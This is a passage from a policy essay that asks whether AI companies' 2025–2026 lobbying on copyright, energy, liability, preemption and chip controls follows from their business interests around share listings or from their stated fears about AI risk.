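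A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to want predictable rules, a good reputation and high estimates of its technology's power. After the sale, its shareholders may object when safety work delays a product. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning listings during 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* links their record lobbying that spring to the coming listings and the midterms.

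The companies' planned share sales may explain why both spent so much, but they cannot explain why the companies disagreed. WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes the Bores primary as part of a proxy war between rivals that were both planning large share sales. OpenAI's investors and president paid for the campaign against Bores, and Anthropic supported the other side. If planning a share sale reliably made companies want either weaker or stricter regulation, the two should have backed the same side.

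Since going public in November, Anthropic has faced pressures that OpenAI will not face until it lists. Anthropic could more easily promise to delay training a new model when a few private investors owned most of its shares. If the delay continues and revenue suffers, that will be a better test of the company's priorities than anything it announced before going public.

### Requests that no catastrophe explains

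Some policy requests have no real connection to the dangers the companies describe. One way to identify them is to ask whether a version that cost the company more would reduce the danger just as well.

**Copyright.** OpenAI and Google both wanted to keep training on copyrighted works for free, and OpenAI cited the race with China. But a law that let American developers use any published work for a fixed fee would give them the same training data. Their models would be just as capable, and authors would be paid. The fear of China explains why developers need access to the data, but only commercial interest explains why it should be free. OpenAI was still lobbying on copyright in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News.

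The China scenario gives the government a reason to approve power lines faster, but it does not explain why taxpayers should subsidise a developer, as OpenAI proposed in 2025. Rather than subsidise a developer unconditionally, the state could require its data centre to protect model weights from foreign spies, for example. Anthropic also wanted much more electricity for AI in its 2025 submission, so OpenAI is not the only company with this interest. If the threat is losing control of AI, faster construction may even increase the danger.

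**Liability.** Google's 2025 request on customers' misuse would protect developers from lawsuits but weaken their reason to prevent the misuse that Google fears.

xAI's lawsuit against California's law on training data belongs here as well. Publishing a summary of training data might help competitors and copyright owners, but it has no clear bearing on whether an AI system would wipe out humanity.

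### Where interest and fear predict the same thing

Commercial interest and the threat model explain several important positions equally well, because a sincere company and a purely selfish one would both have taken them. The table compares some of these with positions that one explanation fits better.

| Position | What commercial interest predicts | What the stated fear predicts |
|---|---|---|
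| Anthropic: keep advanced chips out of China | Support, because controls hold back competitors | Support |
| OpenAI and Google: federal testing without a power to block | Support, because tests bring expertise at little cost | Support, at least as a first step |
| OpenAI: audits for the largest developers | Support, if the audits come with one national rule | Support |
| OpenAI and Google in 2025: override state safety laws without a stated replacement | Support | Opposition, if the fear is misuse or loss of control |
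| Anthropic: a government power to block models | Opposition | Support |

Chip controls are the hardest case in which to tell whether commercial interest or the threat model better explains a company's position. Anthropic has argued for them steadily and in detail, but more documents of the same kind would not settle that question. Anthropic's support for a control that clearly hurt its business, such as a limit on the chips it could install in data centres abroad, would help answer it.
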